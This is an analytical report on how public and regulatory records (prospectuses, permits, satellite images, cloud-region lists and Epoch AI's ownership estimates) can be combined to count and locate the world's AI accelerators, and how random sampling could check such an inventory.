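An announcement about a named site can supply all four facts. Colossus 2, near Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. TechSpot quotes Elon Musk's statement that "110,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs are operational" there. The count is ambiguous because NVIDIA uses the name GB200 for a unit with two B200 GPUs, so 110,000 GB200 units would contain 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean single GPUs when they give such numbers, but it checks other sources before deciding.

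Cloud providers tell customers which accelerators they can rent in each region (a group of data centres in one area). In May 2025, for example, Amazon Web Services began offering B200s in its Oregon region. Customers need to know the model and the rough location, but Amazon has no reason to tell them how many B200s it has or which building they are in.

Permits give the most precise information about the site. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and many local authorities put the documents online. Gas turbines need one too. In July 2025 the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, allowed xAI to run 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts at its first Memphis site. The permit shows heavy electricity use at that address but does not list the chips.

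| Record and example | Chip model | Number | Site | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus (CoreWeave) | Partly | Company total | Number of sites | End of year |
| Capital spending (Meta) | No | No | No | Quarter or year |
| Site announcement (Colossus 2) | Yes | Yes, if the unit is clear | Yes | Approximate |
| Cloud-region list (B200s in Oregon) | Yes | No | Region only | When someone reads the list |
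| Air-quality permit (xAI in Memphis) | No | No | Address | Date of permit |

### Capital spending at Meta and Microsoft

Capital spending is the most regular of these disclosures, so it is tempting to divide it by the price of a chip. Meta spent $72 billion in 2025. If between 25% and 45% of that bought accelerators, at $30,000 to $49,000 each, Meta acquired somewhere between 370,000 and 1.1 million:

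$72 billion × 0.25 ÷ $49,000 ≈ 367,000

$72 billion × 0.45 ÷ $30,000 = 1.08 million

The percentages are guesses, because neither Meta nor Microsoft reports how much of its spending goes on AI or on chips. That spending also pays for land, buildings, power equipment, networking and ordinary servers.

Epoch AI therefore starts from analysts' estimates that Microsoft provided about 21% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in 2024 and Meta about 11%, then checks whether purchases of that size would be a plausible part of each company's capital spending. For 2024, they came to about 30% of that spending at each company. If Meta's share of NVIDIA's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, NVIDIA's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its 2025 estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

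A rough calculation that started from capital spending gave different shares for 2025: 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, against the 13% and 21% that Epoch AI adopted. Epoch AI considers the two sets of figures compatible, which is fair for a market estimate. The gaps are still large in chips. With NVIDIA's compute revenue of $162.4 billion for fiscal 2026 (roughly calendar 2025) and a price of $40,000 per chip, the differences are:

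Meta: $162.4 billion × 0.02 ÷ $40,000 ≈ 81,000

Microsoft: $162.4 billion × 0.03 ÷ $40,000 ≈ 122,000

Either company's capital spending would look normal with or without an entire large cluster. These two are also easier to assess than Google and Amazon because they rely mainly on NVIDIA. Google and Amazon spend heavily on accelerators of their own design, and Amazon's capital spending also includes warehouses for its retail business.

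Companies rarely say how many chips they have bought. In January 2024, Meta announced a plan to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, but it never confirmed whether it had done so. Late in the year, the research firm Omdia estimated that Meta had bought 224,000. Meta may have switched some orders to newer chips, or one of the figures may be wrong. Even an exact purchase figure for the whole company would not show where the chips went, and it would include chips not yet installed.

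### Owner, operator and user

Several companies can truthfully describe the same chips as part of their business. Crusoe developed the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the accelerators and OpenAI uses them. Adding up what the three companies report could count every chip three times.

Databases avoid double counting by choosing one role, such as owner or user. Epoch AI has one database of chip owners and a separate one, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), of the computing power that AI developers use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) assigns each GPU to its owner or operator and does not count it again for the tenant. A baseline also needs to use one role, and the owner is probably the best choice, because tenants can change from month to month while the hardware stays where it is.

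Leasing also makes companies' capital spending harder to compare. Oracle leases its data centres and has told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment, so it tends to get more chips than Meta for each dollar of reported spending. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta in 2025. That alone would suggest Oracle accounted for 6% of NVIDIA's data-centre sales, but Epoch AI estimates 7% to 8%. A developer that rents accelerators from a cloud company normally records the rent as a running cost, so its capital spending may include no chips.

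The owner of the chips in a known data centre is sometimes not identified. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, the summary page of its catalogue of large AI sites, lists Amazon, SpaceXAI, Oracle and Microsoft as owners of the four sites with the most power. It lists no owner for the fifth, the 473-megawatt Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, which carries the name of the data-centre company DayOne. Such companies often rent space and power to customers who bring their own servers. The missing owner matters because Nusajaya has enough power for more than 200,000 current accelerators, and Malaysia is one of the countries where US officials worry most about diversion.

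The operator's nationality affects who can obtain its records. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 48% of them by investment value. The US government could ask those companies directly for inventories, although the host country's law might limit what they hand over.

AI developers, the users at the end of this chain, disclose little about hardware. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. For more than 40% of the models, it found no sign of which chips the developer had used for training. For the rest, the only sign was often a software tool that works with a single manufacturer's chips, which doesn't help locate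 the site where the chips are.

### A dataset of 500 AI supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, tested how much can be learned from public statements. They searched the web for AI supercomputers, used a language model to pick out candidates from the results, and added systems from existing lists. They then looked up each candidate's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. A system qualified if its chips were on one campus and if, when it started running, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system.

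The full list had 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues set aside 113 planned systems, 92 possible duplicates and 150 others that were too small, too uncertain or possibly spread over several sites:

825 − 113 − 92 − 150 = 470

The remaining systems held about 1.2 million accelerators. Public estimates of production up to early 2025 ranged from 9.6 million to 13.1 million, so the dataset included roughly a tenth of them. After also comparing it with other sources, Pilz and colleagues estimated its coverage at 10% to 20%.

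Coverage varied enormously between companies. The second column shows press and analysts' figures for chips held or bought by the end of 2024, mostly H100s and other Hopper chips:

| Company | Reported chips | Chips in the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
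| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

The dataset listed more chips for Meta than for Microsoft, and none for Apple or Tencent. These differences mostly reflect how much each company had chosen to publish. Coverage was just as uneven across chip models. The dataset included roughly a fifth to a third of all H100s, less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and none of the estimated one million H20s sold to China.

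Pilz and colleagues suggest several reasons why operators withhold information. A company may want to keep competitors unsure of its position. It may gain attention by announcing its largest cluster but has nothing to gain from describing its tenth largest. Chinese companies may also want to avoid attention from American regulators, even for chips they imported legally.

Company disclosures can be vague. AWS once described clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s, and Chinese operators sometimes give a number of racks, or one total for several campuses. Entries based on such disclosures in Pilz and colleagues' dataset depend on the researchers' guesses. The starting dates are usually those of the first public report, which the researchers expect to be a few weeks to a few months late.

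The shares by country are more reliable. The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China about 15%. For China, Pilz and colleagues compared their total with an estimate by the market-research firm IDC and again found coverage of 10% to 20%. Because this is close to the worldwide coverage, under-reporting in China probably did not distort the national shares much. However, a baseline needs more than national shares, and this method found no site for most chips.

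### Finding data centres from permits and satellite images

Epoch AI, which helped build that dataset, now marks it as deprecated and directs readers to a newer catalogue that depends less on what companies choose to announce. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the catalogue independently verifies capacity using satellite images and permits. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites.

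The work on each site goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers find a candidate through news, company statements, social media or an earlier search nearby.
2. They look for it in satellite images. A large AI data centre usually has rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation.
3. They estimate the site's power from the cooling equipment and compare the result with permits and company figures.
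4. They identify the chips, or infer the likely model, and convert power into a number of chips.

The third step can be surprisingly accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. Three gallons a minute correspond to one standard unit of cooling, which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

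144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of power for computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The fourth step is weaker, because Epoch AI seldom knows which chips are inside. It usually infers them from the owner's estimated purchases, on the assumption that chips start running one quarter after their sale. It then divides the power for computing equipment by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. That share multiplies the chip's own power by about 1.74 in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. For 100 megawatts of accelerators rated at 1.2 kilowatts each:

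100,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.2 × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

If the building instead held older chips rated at 0.7 kilowatts each, with the same overhead, it would hold about 82,000 of them. An inspector expecting the first estimate of about 48,000 would then find 34,000 more chips than expected, even if the operator had been honest.

The site with the most electrical power does not have the most computing power. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 megawatts and about 818,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. The difference is probably due to Amazon's use of its own Trainium chips.

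The catalogue has grown quickly:

| Date | Sites | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | — | 15% of chips |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% of computing power |
| 3 December 2026 | 96 or more | 46% of computing power |

Koopmanschap and Barten gave the 15% figure for an earlier version of the catalogue, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports the September figure of 46%. The two figures use different units, so the actual growth may have been smaller than the rise from 15% to 46%. The catalogue mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so its chips are newer and faster than average, and its share of all chips is probably below 46%.

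Epoch AI's catalogue covers an estimated 30% to 79% of the world's AI computing power, according to the latest 90% confidence interval. This range depends on Epoch AI's estimate of total chip sales, and Epoch AI chooses the chip model for most sites using related estimates of who bought the chips. The site data are therefore not a fully independent check on the sales figures. The power measurements are more independent, because counting fans on a roof doesn't require knowing what a company bought.

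Data centres below 100 megawatts are the largest known gap, and together they could hold a significant share of the world's AI chips. Standard AWS buildings are another gap, because they can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips without cooling fans visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents), but note that detection may fail below that size. Small facilities also leave fewer public documents, because they have fewer employees and attract less attention.

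Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make the catalogue less concentrated on the United States, but many countries do not put permits online. Researchers studying sites in those countries depend more on images, which show when a building's roof was added but not who owns the servers inside.

### Counting cloud regions

The lists that cloud providers give their customers cover many more countries. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, used them to study which countries have AI computing power on their territory and who controls it. They checked the websites of nine providers that together hold about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and three European companies. For each cloud region, they recorded whether customers could rent accelerators and which kinds.

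They found 225 regions, of which 132 offered accelerators. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suitable for training models. (The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives 32 countries.) The regions look very different by location and by the provider's home:

| | By location | By provider's home |
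|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union / Europe | 27 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | 0 |
| Total | 132 | 132 |

American providers ran at least 61 of the regions with accelerators that were outside the United States. The table is less useful for locating the chips, because it counts a region with a few dozen accelerators the same as one with 100,000. The United States had 20% of the regions with accelerators, but about 75% of the computing power in the dataset of supercomputers.

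In October 2023 the first census of this kind, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins's *Compute North vs. Compute South*, found more cloud regions with GPUs in China (27) than in the United States (22). But 18 American regions and nine Chinese ones offered the A100, and eight American regions and no Chinese ones offered the H100. The census found no region with the A800 or H800, although Pilz and colleagues infer from reported spending that Chinese companies bought at least 200,000 of them that year. Those chips were presumably in private clusters or absent from the public lists.

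Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers, how many GPUs each cloud region had. None was willing or able to give a number, and the providers treat the figures as highly confidential. The experts generally agreed that American regions had more GPUs of any given type than regions elsewhere, so counting regions probably understates the American lead.

OECD's *AI compute* describes a newer version that collects the data automatically. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, queries the software interfaces of seven providers and records accelerators by availability zone, which is smaller than a region but may still contain several data centres. The list includes recent models such as NVIDIA's B300 and Google's TPU v7. It does not yet cover Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave, and it still gives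 no quantities.

When establishing a baseline, these lists are more useful for finding omissions than for counting accelerators. If a country declares no B300s while a provider rents them out in its capital, the declaration is wrong, and an investigator could confirm this by renting one. A missing entry is much weaker evidence that a country has none of a given model, because a provider may keep all its accelerators of that model for itself or for one large customer.

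### Reports that governments require

Governments can require operators to report information they prefer not to publish, and the United States came close to doing so in 2024. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to collect reports on large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries important to national defence.

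After a pilot survey, the bureau set out a permanent system in September 2024. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed quarterly reports from companies that had, or planned to acquire, a cluster able to perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. In H100s, that is:

16-bit numbers: 10<sup>20</sup> ÷ (989 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 101,000

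8-bit numbers: 10<sup>20</sup> ÷ (1,979 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 50,500

The reports would have covered only the very largest sites, with a threshold thousands of times higher than the draft treaty's 16 H100s. But owners would have been legally required to file them, and the government could have compared the resulting list of clusters with sales records. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal appears to have gone no further.

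The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year to a European database. The requirement comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, and is meant to save energy. The first reports were due in September 2024, and the annual deadline is now 15 May. Operators report the site's owner, location, installed power, energy and water use, and other measures of efficiency, but they do not have to report the model or number of their accelerators. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

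The threshold is low enough to be useful. With the same power figures as before, 500 kilowatts is enough for only about 240 current accelerators:

500 kilowatts ÷ (1.2 × 1.74) ≈ 240

A European authority with access to the individual reports would have a list of nearly every building in the EU that could legally hold a sizeable AI cluster, and could calculate the maximum number of accelerators each could run. Most of these buildings will contain mainly ordinary servers, so someone would still have to find out which ones hold large AI clusters. Outsiders can't make this list or these calculations, because the public part of the database gives only national and EU totals.

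Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to document the computing resources used in training and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. An investigator could use the number of operations and the training time to estimate roughly how large a cluster was, but not where it is.

Some operators outside the United States also have to give the US government information about their chips in licence applications under the November 2026 export rule. No country appears to require every operator to declare its AI accelerators by model, number and site.

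### What happens to old pages and lists

CoreWeave's prospectus is a permanent public filing, like a chipmaker's annual report, but a company can edit or delete its data-centre announcements without notice. Local authorities differ in how long they keep permits online.

Cloud providers normally update their region lists in place, and there seems to be no complete public archive of the old versions. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, has captured many public lists at irregular intervals. It cannot log in to a customer account or query a provider's software interface, so information available only in those ways survives only if someone stored it at the time. Part of the October 2023 census survives because Lehdonvirta and colleagues published, for every country, the number of regions with each GPU model. The OECD updates its data regularly but warns that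 changes may appear late and that users should compare versions with caution.

Satellite images remain available even if an operator removes every mention of a data centre. The European Sentinel-2 satellites have photographed most land every few days for about a decade, and their images are free. Commercial companies sell sharper images from their archives. An investigator can use these images to establish when a data centre's roof was built, but not which chips were installed inside.

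Publishing research about operators can lead them to remove information. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the public version of the supercomputer dataset, omits the names and links of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. Epoch AI says it did this to protect its sources and reduce the risk that owners would redact their pages, after reports that attention from American think tanks had made Chinese organisations less open. Anyone who plans to use such pages as a baseline should save copies before publishing an analysis.

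## Combining the records into one count

No single record gives the model, number, owner and location of the world's AI chips, so a baseline has to combine several. Epoch AI has made the fullest public attempt. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates what each large company owned at the end of 2025. By these estimates, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together had over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google had the most, equal to about 5 million H100s.

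### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

The calculation starts with the number of chips each designer has sold, which Epoch AI works out mainly from revenue. NVIDIA's chips are the hard part, because NVIDIA rarely says who bought them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides them among the largest buyers roughly as follows:

1. Take the share of data-centre revenue that NVIDIA attributes to large cloud companies. It was about 45% in the quarter to July 2024 and about 50% a year later.
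2. Split that share using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, gave Microsoft 19% of NVIDIA's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google 5.6%.
3. Convert these into shares of data-centre revenue, which made up about 88% of NVIDIA's total in 2024.
4. Compare the results with the companies' capital spending, and adjust them until they also fit NVIDIA's own statements.
5. Apply the shares to NVIDIA's sales, leaving out the models it designed for China, and add a few percent because the largest buyers pay less per chip.

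The addition in the last step comes from a short formula. If large buyers have a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average price suggests, by a factor of:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06.

The fourth step needs the most judgement, partly because NVIDIA changed its wording. For much of 2025, NVIDIA said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, NVIDIA said that "hyperscalers", now including Meta, accounted for slightly over half. Adding Meta to the earlier group brings its share to about 60%, so the largest buyers' share had fallen, and Epoch AI cut its figure for the January quarter to 53%.

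For other owners Epoch AI uses different evidence. CoreWeave's prospectus shows that the company added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024:

290 million watts ÷ 197,000 ≈ 1,472 watts per GPU

In 2025 CoreWeave reported its power capacity every quarter but not its number of GPUs. Epoch AI divided the added power by the power each GPU model needs, assuming that CoreWeave bought models in the same proportions as NVIDIA's other customers outside China. That gave about 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of the year. Epoch AI then estimated that renting out these GPUs would earn $4.93 billion, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The match supports the count, although the revenue estimate also relies on assumed hourly prices and 80% utilisation.

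SpaceXAI's total of about 550,000 H100-equivalents comes from estimates of its two Memphis sites. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's chips to a single category called "China".

Everything left over goes into "Other", which includes about a quarter of NVIDIA's computing power. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this category, but its *FAQ* suggests that smaller cloud companies are the most important owners in it, alongside research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Government-backed projects outside the United States made up around 15% of NVIDIA's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of that hardware, so government-backed and company-owned chips overlap.

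### Chips or H100-equivalents

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used these estimates to ask how many chips nobody can place:

| Owner | Amount, millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Others | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | |

Koopmanschap and Barten call the 20.2 million "chips", but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The clearest evidence is their figure for China, 1.12 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter about China and technology, lists Epoch AI's estimates for China by chip model. These add up to about 3.2 million chips but only 1.16 million H100-equivalents, because roughly 1.5 million H20s count as just 224,000. The 1.12 million is close to the second total. It is also 5.5% of 20.2 million, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that China has just over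 5% of computing power.

The size of the world total does not show whether it counts chips or H100-equivalents. The rows of a quarterly table that Epoch AI produced in January 2026 add up to about 20.7 million chips and 18.1 million H100-equivalents. The two totals are close because many chips slower than an H100, such as early TPUs, nearly offset the much faster Blackwells.

The 20.2 million figure is in H100-equivalents, so it cannot be compared directly with counts of physical chips. NVIDIA's revenue implies that it had sold 12.6 million to 14.2 million accelerators by October 2026, but those sales cannot be expressed as a fraction of the 20.2 million. Similarly, the US share of 75% comes to about 15 million H100-equivalents, and the number of physical chips in that share could be noticeably higher or lower.

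Epoch AI may have made a similar mistake. It writes that 79,000 undelivered GPUs bring CoreWeave's total to about 520,000. But that total is only 23,000 more than the 497,000 in operation, while the total in H100-equivalents rises by 71,000, so the 79,000 is probably in H100-equivalents.

### The size of the unplaced remainder

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents outside the named companies, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, since a cluster can't contain more computing power than is unaccounted for. The limit is useful because researchers can estimate it without finding any hidden clusters.

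But the million is a judgement rather than a calculated figure, and "traced" overstates how directly the other 15.7 million were tracked. For Microsoft or Meta, Epoch AI has estimated a percentage of NVIDIA's sales without following any chips to their buyer. NVIDIA accounts for about 12 million of the 20.2 million, so an error of one percentage point in a single buyer's share of NVIDIA's total would change the remainder by about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

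Some of the gaps around the remainder are large compared with a million:

| Gap | Size in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| TPUs that Google had made for its own use | Almost 4 million (3.1 to 4.5 million) |
| Other chips that companies design and keep | About 0.9 million for Amazon's Trainium2; Epoch AI doesn't include Meta's own chips |

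The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips left through server builders and small Asian cloud companies, not through the largest buyers. If so, about a fifth of the 3.36 million under "Others" is in China, or nearly half under the upper estimate. Google's TPUs have a known owner, but the range for them is 1.4 million wide, which is more than the million Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for.

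The limit also applies only to chips without a known owner. A named company could run an undeclared cluster for its government, and those chips would be among the 15.7 million. The figures also describe the end of 2025. In the year to October 2026, NVIDIA sold an estimated 5.6 million to 7.2 million more chips, based on the revenue method, or roughly 14 million to 18 million H100-equivalents if they were all B300s.

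### Owners without addresses

Even a correct list of owners would not be a baseline, because it would not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Records* lists the data's fields as period, chip designer, owner and chip type. Epoch AI says that tracking which country the chips are in is outside the project's scope for now, and that American cloud companies often build abroad.

Estimates of how many chips a company owns don't show where those chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents from NVIDIA in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000. The rest were in transit, in storage or at Oracle's other sites. Epoch AI's data-centre catalogue gives addresses, but it covers less than half of the world's AI computing power.

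Epoch AI treats whichever company seems to control the chips as their owner, even if investors own part of the hardware or a lender has a claim on it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading AI developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but nearly all of these are already counted in the totals for owners such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

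### How errors enter the total

On 15 April 2026, nine days after publishing the owner estimates, Epoch AI corrected them. According to its *Changelog* (2026), it had failed to subtract Oracle's NVIDIA chips from "Other", so it had counted them under both Oracle and "Other". The correction removed around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the world total.

That is almost as much as all of China's official holdings. If the 3.36 million is the corrected figure, as the paper's date suggests, the remainder had been about 30% too large, and an analyst using it in that first week could have spent a long time looking for a million chips that did not exist.

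Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the underlying sales estimates records other revisions from the same few months:

| Date | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Google seemed to have moved to newer TPUs sooner | 36% more TPU computing power, but only 5% more TPUs |
| 29 January | Code had used higher NVIDIA prices than intended | Almost none, after Epoch AI also raised its price assumptions |
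| 23 March | Amazon's own figures replaced estimates based on its data centres | Trainium2 fell from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million |

The Trainium2 revision took away 1.1 million chips. At Epoch AI's conversion rate of 0.674, that is about 740,000 H100-equivalents.

The "Other" category is especially sensitive to mistakes because Epoch AI calculates it by subtracting the named owners' chips from the total. If the estimate for Microsoft is too low, the missing chips are counted in "Other", where they can't be distinguished from chips whose owner is unknown. When "Other" is large, it makes sense to recheck the estimates for named owners before searching for hidden clusters.

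Combining records can also expose an error. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for Abilene, or $100,000 each. Epoch AI pointed out that complete racks typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU. Either the $40 billion also covered other things, or the order was for more chips.

### Two totals for China

ChinaTalk puts China's computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This is two and a half times the 1.12 million in Epoch AI's owner data. Most of the gap disappears once the two totals are divided into the same parts, in millions of H100-equivalents:

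| | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 | 1.12 | Probably revisions to the data |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 0.20 | Not included | Scope |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.66, in a separate category | Evidence |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 1.03 | Included under the foreign owner | Definition |
| Total | 2.84 | 1.78 | |

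The rented chips are the largest item, and whether to count them depends only on the definition used. ChinaTalk estimates how much computing power Chinese companies can use, while Epoch AI estimates how much they own. A baseline records where the chips are, so an Oracle cluster in Malaysia that ByteDance rents belongs in Malaysia's total. ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips is also its weakest, because it comes from a simulation with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million that includes an allowance for undiscovered arrangements. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

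Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's count is 1.82 million and Epoch AI's is 1.78 million. The two counts are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei from Epoch AI. ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, based on how much computing power China's AI models seem to need, and says it came out at nearly the same 2.8 million before anyone compared the two results. That is better support than the match with Epoch AI, though ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude.

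The evidence really differs only on smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates 378,000 smuggled chips and Epoch AI estimates 466,000. This difference in chip counts explains roughly half of the gap in computing power. The rest comes from the chip models, since Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is near both totals without rented chips. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals only about 0.8 million. An inspector would need to establish which one it counts before treating a difference from those totals as a discrepancy.

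### Fields that join one record to another

Epoch AI combines totals, but a baseline that lists named sites would have to combine individual entries, which requires the records to share a field.

| Records | Shared field | Common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's list and server builder's file | Accelerator serial number | Several GPUs on one board share a number |
| Server builder's file and reseller's invoice | Server serial number or order number | The reseller recorded only a quantity |
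| Export licence and export declaration | Licence number | The goods left from Asia |
| Export declaration and carrier's papers | Internal Transaction Number | A forwarder split or merged the load |
| Export entry and import entry | Waybill number | The goods changed carrier on the way |
| Chipmaker's list and site inventory | Serial number, or UUID with a conversion list | Technicians replaced the part |
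| Chipmaker's revenue and trade statistics | None, only period and total value | The two use different meanings of "where" |

A serial number is the best field for matching records because it stays with the chip through every sale. Order, licence and waybill numbers identify a transaction, so they link documents about one shipment but don't help after a resale. If no numbers match, an investigator has to compare company names, dates, models and quantities. Company names are unreliable because a licence may name a subsidiary in Singapore while the site inventory names its parent.

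When only totals match up, the result is a discrepancy without an explanation. Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but NVIDIA found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

The missing 50,000 could be in China, in a warehouse or at a site that NVIDIA did not visit. If both records had contained serial numbers, investigators would at least know which chips to look for.

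### A census of existing chips

In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a joined record of this kind. A hardware guarantee is a secure processor, built in next to an AI chip, that can prove what the chip has been doing. Existing chips have no such processor, so they suggest a "census" of these chips, drawn from chipmakers' records and any government registries. Inspectors would then inspect randomly chosen chips to check that the registered owner still has them and that they are not part of an unregistered cluster. Some owners might later send chips back for refitting.

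They expect the census to reach very high coverage "relatively easily" because a few multinational companies own most of the chips, house them in a limited number of large data centres, and must keep records under export controls. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own over 70% of the computing power, which supports the point about concentration. The point about export records is weaker, because the record-keeping rule generally doesn't cover domestic American sales.

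Aarne and Petrie don't expect perfect coverage, because governments may be able to make companies falsify their records and nobody could conclusively rule out a secret state data centre. They think the census could reduce the unknown amount until it is no worse than other marginal sources of computing power, such as gaming cards. They don't estimate that amount.

### Checking a list with 299 chips

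Once a list exists, inspectors can test it without visiting every chip. Suppose a fraction *p* of the entries is false, meaning that the chip isn't where the list puts it. If inspectors pick *n* entries at random, the chance that they find at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To have a 95% chance of catching a list that is 1% false, they need a sample large enough that 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> is at most 0.05:

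*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 chips. The answer hardly depends on the length of the list, so 299 will do for 100,000 chips or for 10 million. Aarne and Petrie apply the same formula to factory testing, where checking one device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. (They describe the formula as the chance of drawing none of them, but the 63% is the chance of drawing at least one.)

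The sample grows quickly when the false share is small. For a list of 10 million chips:

| False share | False entries | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | About 30,000 |

Detecting a single false group of 16 chips, the draft treaty's threshold, would take a sample of about 1.7 million. Random checks can protect a baseline against large-scale cheating but not against one small missing cluster.

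Inspectors must also draw the chips one by one. It would be tempting to save travel by checking every GPU in four racks of 72, which makes 288. But if the false entries are whole racks, and 1% of racks are false, the chance of catching one falls to:

1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup> ≈ 3.9%

Lists compiled honestly also contain errors. If four years of repairs have made 1.8% of the entries wrong, a sample of 299 will include about five harmless mismatches.

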